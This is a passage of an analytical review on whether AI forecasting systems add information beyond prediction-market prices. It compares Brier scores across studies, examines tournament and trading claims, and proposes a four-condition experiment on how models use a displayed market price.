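| Vaticinus Research | 56 | 0.131 | 0.087 | 0.044 |
| Dominus | 57 | 0.1003 | 0.0830 | 0.017 |

The extra question in the second analysis can't explain this, because adding a question can't reduce the sum of squared errors, and the price's sum fell from about 7.3 in the first analysis to 5.7 in the second. The two analyses must have used different prices.

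Dominus used the due-date price. Vaticinus Research calls its reference only a "pre-fixed snapshot", but it is probably the freeze value from nine days earlier. *AIA Forecaster* supports this. It reports a Brier score of 0.0965 for the price in the prompts on 76 market questions from the same round, so the scores on those questions also add up to 7.3. The 20 additional questions had probably not resolved, and they would have added very little to the total if the developers scored the price on them against a later crowd forecast, as FRI did at the time.

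Those nine days included the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and ended on the day Joe Biden left the presidential race. The superforecasters were working during that period, so they could use news that the older price didn't reflect. About 60% of their edge over that price disappears when they are compared with the due-date price instead.

The 0.09 nats that the superforecasters added would probably shrink as well, though nobody seems to have calculated by how much. Models without search had none of the news from those nine days, so part of the gap between them and the superforecasters reflects access to news rather than better judgement. The due-date price may be slightly too strict a reference for the superforecasters, because they could have made some forecasts before the final day.

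### A system that lost to the market but improved on it

*AIA Forecaster*, published in November 2025 by a lab at the hedge fund Bridgewater, describes a system that does its own research. The developers tested it on 322 markets about politics, economics and AI. Each market had been open for at least a week and had traded at least 5,000 contracts. The system forecast each one on five dates, for a total of 1,610 forecasts.

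The market price was more accurate than the AI system, but combining the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, lowered the Brier score from 0.111 for the price alone to 0.106, an improvement of about 4%. This is the best published evidence that an AI system can add information that the price in a busy market doesn't already reflect.

The estimate is less certain than 1,610 forecasts would suggest, because the five forecasts on each market share one outcome.

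Leaked answers are a bigger worry, because the markets had already resolved when the system searched for news. If a search result reveals the outcome and the system answers with certainty, the combined forecast's error is two-thirds of the price's error. This lowers the Brier score on an average question by five-ninths, or about 0.06. Such leaks in 7.5% of the forecasts would account for the whole gain if the system neither helped nor hurt on the rest. The developers estimate that 1.65% of search results contain later information. Most of those results probably don't reveal the outcome, but each forecast draws on several results.

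In the developers' live test, where answers could not leak, the system scored 0.1002 and the market price scored 0.1111 (lower is better). This is encouraging, but the developers acknowledge that 64 markets are too few to show whether the system is more accurate than the price.

The system beat the price by more on ForecastBench's July 2024 market questions, scoring 0.075 against the price's 0.097, but that result deserves less weight. The developers describe the 76 questions in the test as resolved, yet only 57 market questions from that round had resolved by August 2026. At least 19 must therefore still have been open when the developers published, so the scores on those questions cannot be based on real outcomes.

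*AI Forecasting in 2026* also finds no conclusive evidence in the studies claiming that AI systems have matched superforecasters on past questions, though it calls *AIA Forecaster* the most careful of them. Metaculus runs its own live tournaments, so it has some interest in that conclusion.

The AIA result is consistent with the estimate of 0.001 nats, because the AIA system could search for news and most of FRI's standard runs could not. The system's poor live scores without search also suggest most of its contribution comes from research.

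### The AI win in the Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times, AI systems also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The win shows that AI systems can compete with strong amateur forecasters, but it is only weak evidence that they add information. Entrants score points for staying close to the truth for as long as possible, which rewards frequent updating. A bot that checked the news or a market price every hour would have an advantage over a person who looked once a week, even if it contributed no analysis. One question was about the price of Brent crude, for which anyone can look up futures prices. The reported results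 do not compare the winning bot with the community prediction or with any market.

Luck also matters in a tournament as short as the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. An AI system from the startup Preseen came third in the spring, had dropped to about 40th by July, and finished the summer outside the top five. Metaculus users had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup.

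The human field was also weaker than it could have been. Metaculus (2026) lets bots enter the Cup but not win prizes, and human entrants compete for a modest $5,000. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) calls the results "more like exhibition results" than stringent contests, even though its author works with Preseen and might be expected to promote them.

In Metaculus's own comparisons, a team of professional forecasters outscored a team of the best bots in each of four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, on questions that both had answered, although one of the four gaps was not statistically significant. The professionals were still ahead in Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results*, which cover January to April 2026. The Cup result is more recent, and bots may have improved in between, but the Cup compares individual entrants with one another, not with a team of professionals.

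### Do trading profits show that AI systems know more?

A trader can only profit consistently by knowing something the price does not reflect, so profits are more direct evidence of added value than a tournament ranking. *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that Theo Summer, a cofounder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi. The Hindustan Times ranks this as the sixth-best return in the exchange's history. It also reports that FutureSearch's Kalshi portfolio has grown by 6% since June from an initial $100,000.

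Added information, measured in nats, can be converted into growth in a trader's wealth. If she stakes the share of her money that makes it grow fastest in the long run, pays no fees and never moves the price, the natural logarithm of her wealth grows on average by the number of nats she adds per bet. Going from $35 to $1.94 million raises that logarithm by about 10.9. This would take about 120 successive bets at the superforecasters' 0.09 nats per bet, and about 9,100 at the standard models' 0.0012.

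According to Astral Codex Ten, AI traders can bet on hundreds of markets a week, so 9,100 bets in seven months is possible. But an advantage of 0.0012 nats per bet means correctly disagreeing with a 60% price by only about 2.4 points, and fees and the gap between buying and selling prices could easily wipe that out. The trader probably had a considerably larger advantage per bet, perhaps because he found neglected markets with large pricing errors. He told the blog's author that he couldn't do it again because his system had already taken most of the easy profits.

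Speed may explain much of the profit. If a court rules at noon and the price takes ten minutes to adjust, a system that trades at 12:01 uses information that the price doesn't yet reflect. That advantage disappears once other traders read the news, so a comparison with the price at the end of the day would show no edge. Astral Codex Ten also points out that AI can check far more markets than a person can, which is valuable even if its judgement on each is no better than a person's.

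These accounts come largely from the founders of companies that sell forecasts. They are also subject to selection bias, because some of Kalshi's many traders will have extraordinary runs by chance, and people who lose money rarely tell journalists. In Summer's case, a human may have chosen the markets and the stakes, so the profit can't be credited to the AI alone. FutureSearch's 6% over about three months is hard to interpret without knowing how many bets it made and how much they varied. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, all six models lost money on Kalshi.

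### Where are the gains, and which systems make them?

Dominus and two smaller studies found that forecasters do best against the market when the price is near 50%. For the average forecaster, this could reflect ignorance more than insight. Someone who answers 50% to every question matches the market exactly when the price is 50%, but when the price is 2% and correct, their Brier score is worse than the market's by 0.48², or 0.23, on average.

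The weaker pattern that remains among stronger forecasters is consistent with how wrong a price can plausibly be at different levels. A price of 2% can be too high by at most two points, and correcting that gains only 0.0004. It can be too low by much more, but only if traders missed something important. A price of 50% can be off by ten points in either direction without traders having made an obvious mistake, and correcting that gains 0.01.

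Dominus also reports that when the market's Brier score on a question is worse by 1 unit, the average forecaster's is worse by only about 0.67. This is weaker evidence than it looks that forecasters correct a third of the market's mistakes, because someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question and would appear to correct all of them. Grouping questions by price is more reliable because the groups do not depend on the outcomes.

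The superforecasters had more questions priced near 50%, but this does not seem to explain their edge. When Dominus adjusted for the difference, their edge changed only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

The systems that seem to add value, Cassi's and AIA's, both do research and combine several forecasts. Each agent in the AIA system chooses new searches based on what it has already found. In the AIA tests, averaging ten forecasts improved the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.114. A supervising model that searched for evidence to settle disagreements between the ten forecasts reached 0.1125. One that only read the forecasts and chose its own answer scored 0.117, worse than the average. This suggests that the supervising model's improvement came from the new evidence rather than the extra reasoning.

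Some improvements in accuracy add no information. The AIA developers found that their system was too cautious, so they multiplied the log-odds of its forecasts by √3, which moves 70% to about 81%. This improved the score from 0.114 to 0.108. But a log-odds regression that combines the forecasts with a market price would give the same result with or without this adjustment, because the fitted weight on the forecasts would shrink to compensate.

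Metaculus's autumn 2025 survey of 39 bot makers agrees with the AIA tests. Bots that used more research sources scored higher (a correlation of 0.42), and winners made about 28 calls to language models per question, compared with 7 for the rest. Among the winners, those who checked their bots against the community prediction during development tended to do slightly worse, though this could be chance (p = 0.08). The survey was small and asked about many practices, so some of these correlations are probably accidental. Seven of the top ten bot makers in the spring 2026 tournament were hobbyists, so money and time were not decisive.

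It is still unclear whether Cassi's edge comes from better analysis or from better prices on other markets. Looking up the same market's price on the due date would give an edge of zero, so it cannot explain the result. But a system answering a play-money question from Manifold could beat Manifold's price without any analysis of its own by submitting the price of a busy Polymarket contract on the same event. Breaking the edge down by platform would help to test this. If the edge appeared only on Manifold and Metaculus questions, borrowed prices would be a likely explanation, but an edge on busy Polymarket contracts would be much harder to explain this way.

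## When should a forecaster see the crowd's number, and what should be done with it?

A forecaster can combine a model's judgment with a market price in three ways. The simplest is to put the price in the prompt and let the model weigh it with the other evidence. Another is to hide the price from the model and combine the two numbers afterwards with a formula, such as a weighted average. The third is to get an estimate from the model first, then show it the price and let it revise.

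A model that sees the market price can detect when that price is stale or comes from an empty market, but a formula with fixed weights can't. However, a formula can't overreact to a striking news story, and it requires a separate forecast that anyone can inspect later. Having the model commit to a forecast before it sees the price also produces a separate forecast and still lets the model judge the price, but it may stick too closely to its first answer. No study seems to have compared all three procedures on the same questions, though some have compared two.

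### Revising after a first estimate

The earliest of these comparisons is in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*. Schoenegger and colleagues gave 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament to two models from 2023, GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each model answered every question three times with a range of probabilities, and the researchers took the midpoint as its forecast. After each answer, they told the model the median human forecast and asked it to adjust its own as it saw fit.

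| Model | Brier score of first forecast | After seeing the human median | Simple average of model and human median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Both models improved significantly, and they revised their forecasts more when they had started further from the median (correlations of 0.88 and 0.87). But averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate than letting the models revise.

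That last result is less secure than the improvement itself, because Schoenegger and colleagues planned the before-and-after comparison in advance but added the comparison with the average later. Their test also treats each model's 93 forecasts as independent, although the three forecasts on each question share one outcome, so the reported p-values of 0.011 and 0.001 overstate the evidence. They don't report a Brier score for the human median that the models saw, so readers can't tell whether copying it would have beaten both the revision and the average.

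The models' revisions also reflect their instructions. The prompt said that a single forecaster rarely beats the crowd, then asked the model to balance the risk of giving the crowd too little weight against the risk of relying on it too much. The prompt in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) instead gives a model two other forecasters' probabilities and reasons, and tells it not to feel obliged to update. It also asks the model which evidence it had missed, which the model couldn't learn from a price alone.

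A model may change its answer on a second attempt even without new information. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), a study of how groups of models reach consensus, controls for this by comparing revisions made after seeing other participants' estimates with revisions made after a prompt that only asks the model to reconsider. Schoenegger and colleagues had no such control, so a second attempt alone could explain some of the improvement they found. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because the size of each revision was closely linked to the distance to the median.

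A model that has committed to an answer could also revise it too little or too much. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) describes both tendencies in language models. In its experiments, a model answers a two-option question about latitude, then receives advice from another model. The prompt states the adviser's accuracy, so the right revision can be calculated. If a model is 80% confident (odds of 4) and an independent adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the odds should fall by a factor of 0.7 / 0.3, to about 1.7, or 63%. A market price has no accuracy figure attached, so there is no equally simple standard for judging a revision towards it.

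### A price in the prompt

In their study of words used in earnings calls, Kim and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter when the model has the price from the start. The model, GPT-5.1, could read the previous call's transcript and up to 100 news items. The Kalshi prices dated from at least a week before each call.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model with transcript and news, without the price | 0.1991 |
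| Price added as one more item of context | 0.1674 |
| Price presented as a prior to update | 0.1470 |
| Price alone | 0.1402 |
| Mixture of 70% price and 30% updated forecast | 0.1392 |

The prompt that presents the market price as a prior instructs the model to decide whether the price is too high, too low or fair, and to lean toward it when uncertain. Kim and colleagues credit the better score to reasoning about the price, but the instruction to lean toward the price could have produced much of the gain by keeping forecasts closer to an accurate number.

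The updated forecasts did contain some useful information. The table and the formula for a blend's Brier score imply that the mean squared distance between these forecasts and the price was about 0.0145, a typical gap of 12 percentage points. If these differences had been pure noise, the model's score would have been worse than the price's by 0.0145, but it was worse by only 0.0068.

The mixture still scored only 0.001 better than the price, and a better weight would not have helped. The same calculation puts the best weight on the updated forecast at about 27%, close to the 30% that Kim and colleagues chose on separate data, and both weights give a score that rounds to 0.1392. Their text gives the price's score as 0.1441 in one place, which would make the gain about five times as large, but both tables that list it have 0.1402.

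Mixing the price with the updated forecast uses the price twice, because the updated forecast already takes it into account. Kim and colleagues don't report a mixture of the price and the forecast made without it. Some such mixture would beat the price if that forecast and the price typically differed by more than 24 points.

Models seem to make less extreme forecasts than the market when its price is close to certainty. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) presents Prophet Arena, a benchmark that gives models market data alongside other sources. Most models stayed near the market price but rarely matched it when it was close to certainty, although GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed it more closely than others. The comparison includes only outcomes that happened, so any caution looks like a mistake. But if a market price of 97% is right, a model that answers 90% worsens its expected Brier score by 0.0049.

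### Murphy's agent and the price

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* tests whether better note-keeping helps a model combine a market price with what it finds. Murphy's system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, searches and reads for up to ten steps. Its prompt includes the market estimate and its date. At each step, the model updates a record of its current probability, its confidence, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. The model writes down each new probability itself rather than calculating it with Bayes' rule, despite the system's name. Murphy runs the agent five times on each question and combines the answers.

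The test used 200 resolved ForecastBench market questions from two rounds in late 2025. Submitting the price unchanged scored 81.5 on the Brier Index. The next table compares agents with and without the record, all of which had the price and search.

| Model | Brier Index without the record | Change with the record | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.87 | +5.34 | 3.32 to 7.72 |
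| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.07 | +4.06 | 2.38 to 6.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.41 | −0.62 | −1.49 to 0.21 |

Without the record, all three agents scored below the market price given in their prompts. With the record, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 84.2. The full system, also built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 83.8. This was 2.3 points above the market price, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The full system's 83.8 and the agent's 84.2 come from different configurations. In the test of the record, Murphy took the plain average of the five probabilities. For the comparison with the price, he averaged their log-odds and then applied a correction for each question source, fitted to other resolved forecasts. Readers therefore can't use the gain from the record to calculate the full system's lead over the price.

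A few questions could account for the whole lead. The full system trailed the price by 0.1 points in the October round and led it by 5.1 in November. Its Brier score was about 0.026 and the price's was 0.034, which adds up to a difference of 1.6 over 200 questions. Only about 25 of those questions resolved to yes. If the price is 5%, the system answers 50% and the event happens, the system's score on that question beats the price's by 0.65. Two or three such questions would produce the entire lead. A few leaked outcomes could also produce it, since the test used past events.

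It is also unclear why the record helped. Murphy found that answers varied less between runs with it, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro their average standard deviation fell from 9.4 to 3.0 percentage points. Averaging five runs already removes most of this noise, so the lower variation probably explains only a small part of the gain. The record may help the model write better searches, as Murphy suggests. It may also keep the model's forecasts closer to the price, since the model receives its previous probability at every step and gives its first one after a prompt containing the price. Comparing the forecasts' average distance from the price with and without the record would help test this.

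Unfinished runs might matter too. Without the record, a run that ends without an answer counts as 50%, while an agent with the record can fall back on its latest probability. Even one failed run in five would raise an average forecast of 3% to about 12%. Murphy left out another model, Kimi K2.5, because without the record it submitted only 6.2% of its market forecasts.

The wording of the prompt had a large effect even without search. Murphy's model scored 70.6 on market and dataset questions combined with his own prompt, and 65.3 with the template from ForecastBench's simplest entries. Both prompts included the market price. A poor score from a model that was given the price may therefore reflect the prompt's wording as much as the model's ability to use the price.

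### Leaving the blend to a formula

Combining a model's forecast with the market price by formula can only help if the forecast contains information that the price lacks. Tao and colleagues averaged the forecasts of four models that had not seen the market prices, then combined that average with the prices. The models' average scored 0.219 and the market 0.176 (lower is better). An equal blend scored 0.189, and a blend that gave the market 80% of the weight scored 0.179, slightly worse than the market alone.

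No other positive weight on the models would have beaten the market either. The scores imply that the models' average typically differed from the price by 18 points, a mean squared difference of about 0.034. Random differences of that size would have made the models' score 0.034 worse than the market's. It was actually 0.043 worse, so the models' departures from the price were slightly worse than random on these questions.

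On other markets, a blend that gave the system in *AIA Forecaster* about a third of the weight improved on the price. Tao and colleagues took the 80% market weight they tried from Halawi and colleagues, who had found that a blend could beat both the crowd and the model. A weight that works for one system and one set of markets may therefore not work for others. A forecaster who has no resolved questions of the same kind to test a weight on is safer keeping the price unchanged than borrowing a weight from another study.

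A formula can also start from the price and add evidence one piece at a time. Murphy tried this by asking a model to rate from 0 to 10 how typical each set of search results would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it were not. He added 0.5 to each rating to avoid dividing by zero, so ratings of 8 and 4 multiply the odds by 8.5 / 4.5, or 1.9. Successive searches often return overlapping news, so he raised each factor to a power below 1 to limit double counting. At a power of 0.35, the best value for his most accurate version, the factor of 1.9 shrinks to 1.25 and moves a price of 45% to about 51%.

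On 80 market and dataset questions, this method scored 65.7, compared with 63.1 for the starting probabilities alone and 70.4 for the agent that wrote its own probabilities. Murphy had chosen the power on the same 80 questions, which should have favoured the method. Explicit arithmetic was still less accurate than the model's own judgement here, perhaps because the ratings were poor measures of the evidence.

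### A test with four conditions

Researchers could learn more about how a model uses the price by asking it the same question in four conditions:

- **Withheld:** the model gets the question and a fixed set of articles without any crowd forecast.
- **Revealed:** it gets the same material and the market price.
- **Committed, then revealed:** it answers without the price, then sees the price and answers again.
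- **Altered:** it gets the same material and a false number described as the market price.

Each condition needs many runs, all in new conversations, because answers vary. The researchers should also remove quoted odds from the articles.

| Comparison | What it identifies in the forecasts | What it identifies in the traces |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld and revealed | The total effect of seeing the price | Whether the price changes the choice of base rate and evidence |
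| First and second answers in the committed condition | How far the model revises an estimate it reached without the price | Which reasons appear only after the price |
| Revealed and second committed answer | Whether it matters when the model sees the price | Whether an early price changes which evidence the model discusses |
| Revealed and altered | How closely the answer follows the number | Whether the reasons change to fit the number |

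Two further prompts make the results easier to interpret. One asks a model that has already committed to a forecast to reconsider it without seeing a number, as in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*. The other shows the altered number but describes it as random. The description matters because models respond to the source of a message as well as its content. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) separates the two by attributing the same kind of answer to friends, human experts or other language models, and finds that models give more weight to human experts than to other models.

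### One question in all four conditions

In the earlier metro example, the line has to open before 1 December. The market price is 45%, the safety certificate is still missing, and three of twelve similar lines opened by their announced dates. The averages in this table are invented.

| Condition | Number shown | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | None | 20% |
| Revealed | Market price of 45% | 43% |
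| Committed, then revealed | Market price of 45%, after the first answer | 20%, then 34% |
| Altered | False market price of 75% | 64% |
| Reconsider only | None | 20%, then 23% |
| Random number | 75%, described as random | 26% |

Seeing the real price moves the answer from 20% to 43%, almost all the way to the market price. This shift is the total effect of the price, and it could be sensible or excessive.

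The altered condition shows that the model is following the displayed price, because raising that price by 30 points raises the model's answer by 21. If the model had reached 43% because the mention of a market made it read the articles more carefully, its answer would have stayed near 43% when the price changed.

When the prompt labels the 75% as random, the model's answer is still 6 points higher than with no number. This is anchoring, because a random number is irrelevant to the forecast. Labeling the same 75% as a market price raises the answer by another 38 points. Those 38 points reflect the extra weight the model gives a market price, and whether that weight is justified depends on how accurate similar prices have been.

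In the committed condition, the model moves up by 14 points, compared with 3 when it merely reconsiders, so the price accounts for about 11. The final answer of 34% is well below the 43% in the revealed condition. This may be because the model sticks to its first number, or because it reads the evidence differently when it sees the price early.

The researchers could separate these explanations by starting a new conversation that includes the notes from the first answer but not its probabilities, then showing the model the price. An answer near 43% would suggest that the model had been sticking to its first number, while one near 34% would suggest that the notes, written before the model saw the price, caused the difference.

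The traces provide further clues. Suppose the model writes that the missing certificate will probably delay the opening, then sees the price and writes that certificates sometimes arrive quickly. The articles are the same, so if the model rarely gives this reason when it reconsiders without being shown a number, the price probably prompted it. If the model calls the successful test trains decisive when the price is 75% but a minor point when it is 45%, it is fitting its reasons to the price.

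None of this shows which procedure forecasts best. A formula that puts one-third of the weight on the withheld forecast would give 37%, but researchers can't judge from whether the line opens which of 34%, 37% and 43% was the best estimate. They could compare the revealed forecasts, the second committed answers, the formula and the price alone over several hundred resolved questions. They should estimate the formula's weight on a separate set of questions and exclude the altered condition from the comparison, because its forecasts respond to false information.

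### What users and evaluators need

A shopkeeper deciding whether to rent premises near the new station wants the best available probability and has no reason to hide the market price from the model. She should use the procedure that has been most accurate on similar questions. If she has no record of past accuracy and the market is actively traded, the market price alone is a sensible default.

The right procedure may also vary by question. *TimeSeek* proposes that a system choose each time whether to accept the market price, make its own forecast, or search before forecasting. A search is unlikely to improve much on a price of 97% in a busy market when nothing has changed, but it is more likely to be worthwhile when the price is 55% and the safety authority issued a ruling an hour ago.

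Even a user who wants a blend benefits from having the model's separate forecast. If the market rises from 45% to 60% on trading alone, the shopkeeper can put the new price into the formula and get 47% instead of 37%, without running the model again. If the price rose because of news that the model's 20% forecast doesn't account for, she should run the model again.

An evaluator who wants to know what the model contributes needs forecasts made without seeing the price. *AIA Forecaster* warns that access to prices can hide differences in forecasting ability, especially when people use the results to predict performance where no market exists. For example, a model that scored well by following prices may be little help to a manufacturer who wants to know whether a supplier will deliver on time.

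The evaluator may also want to test the product that users will receive. If that product normally receives the price, the evaluator should measure its accuracy with the price revealed and compare its score with that of the price. Developers could serve both purposes by publishing the model's forecast from before it received the price, its final forecast, and the price with the time it was recorded.
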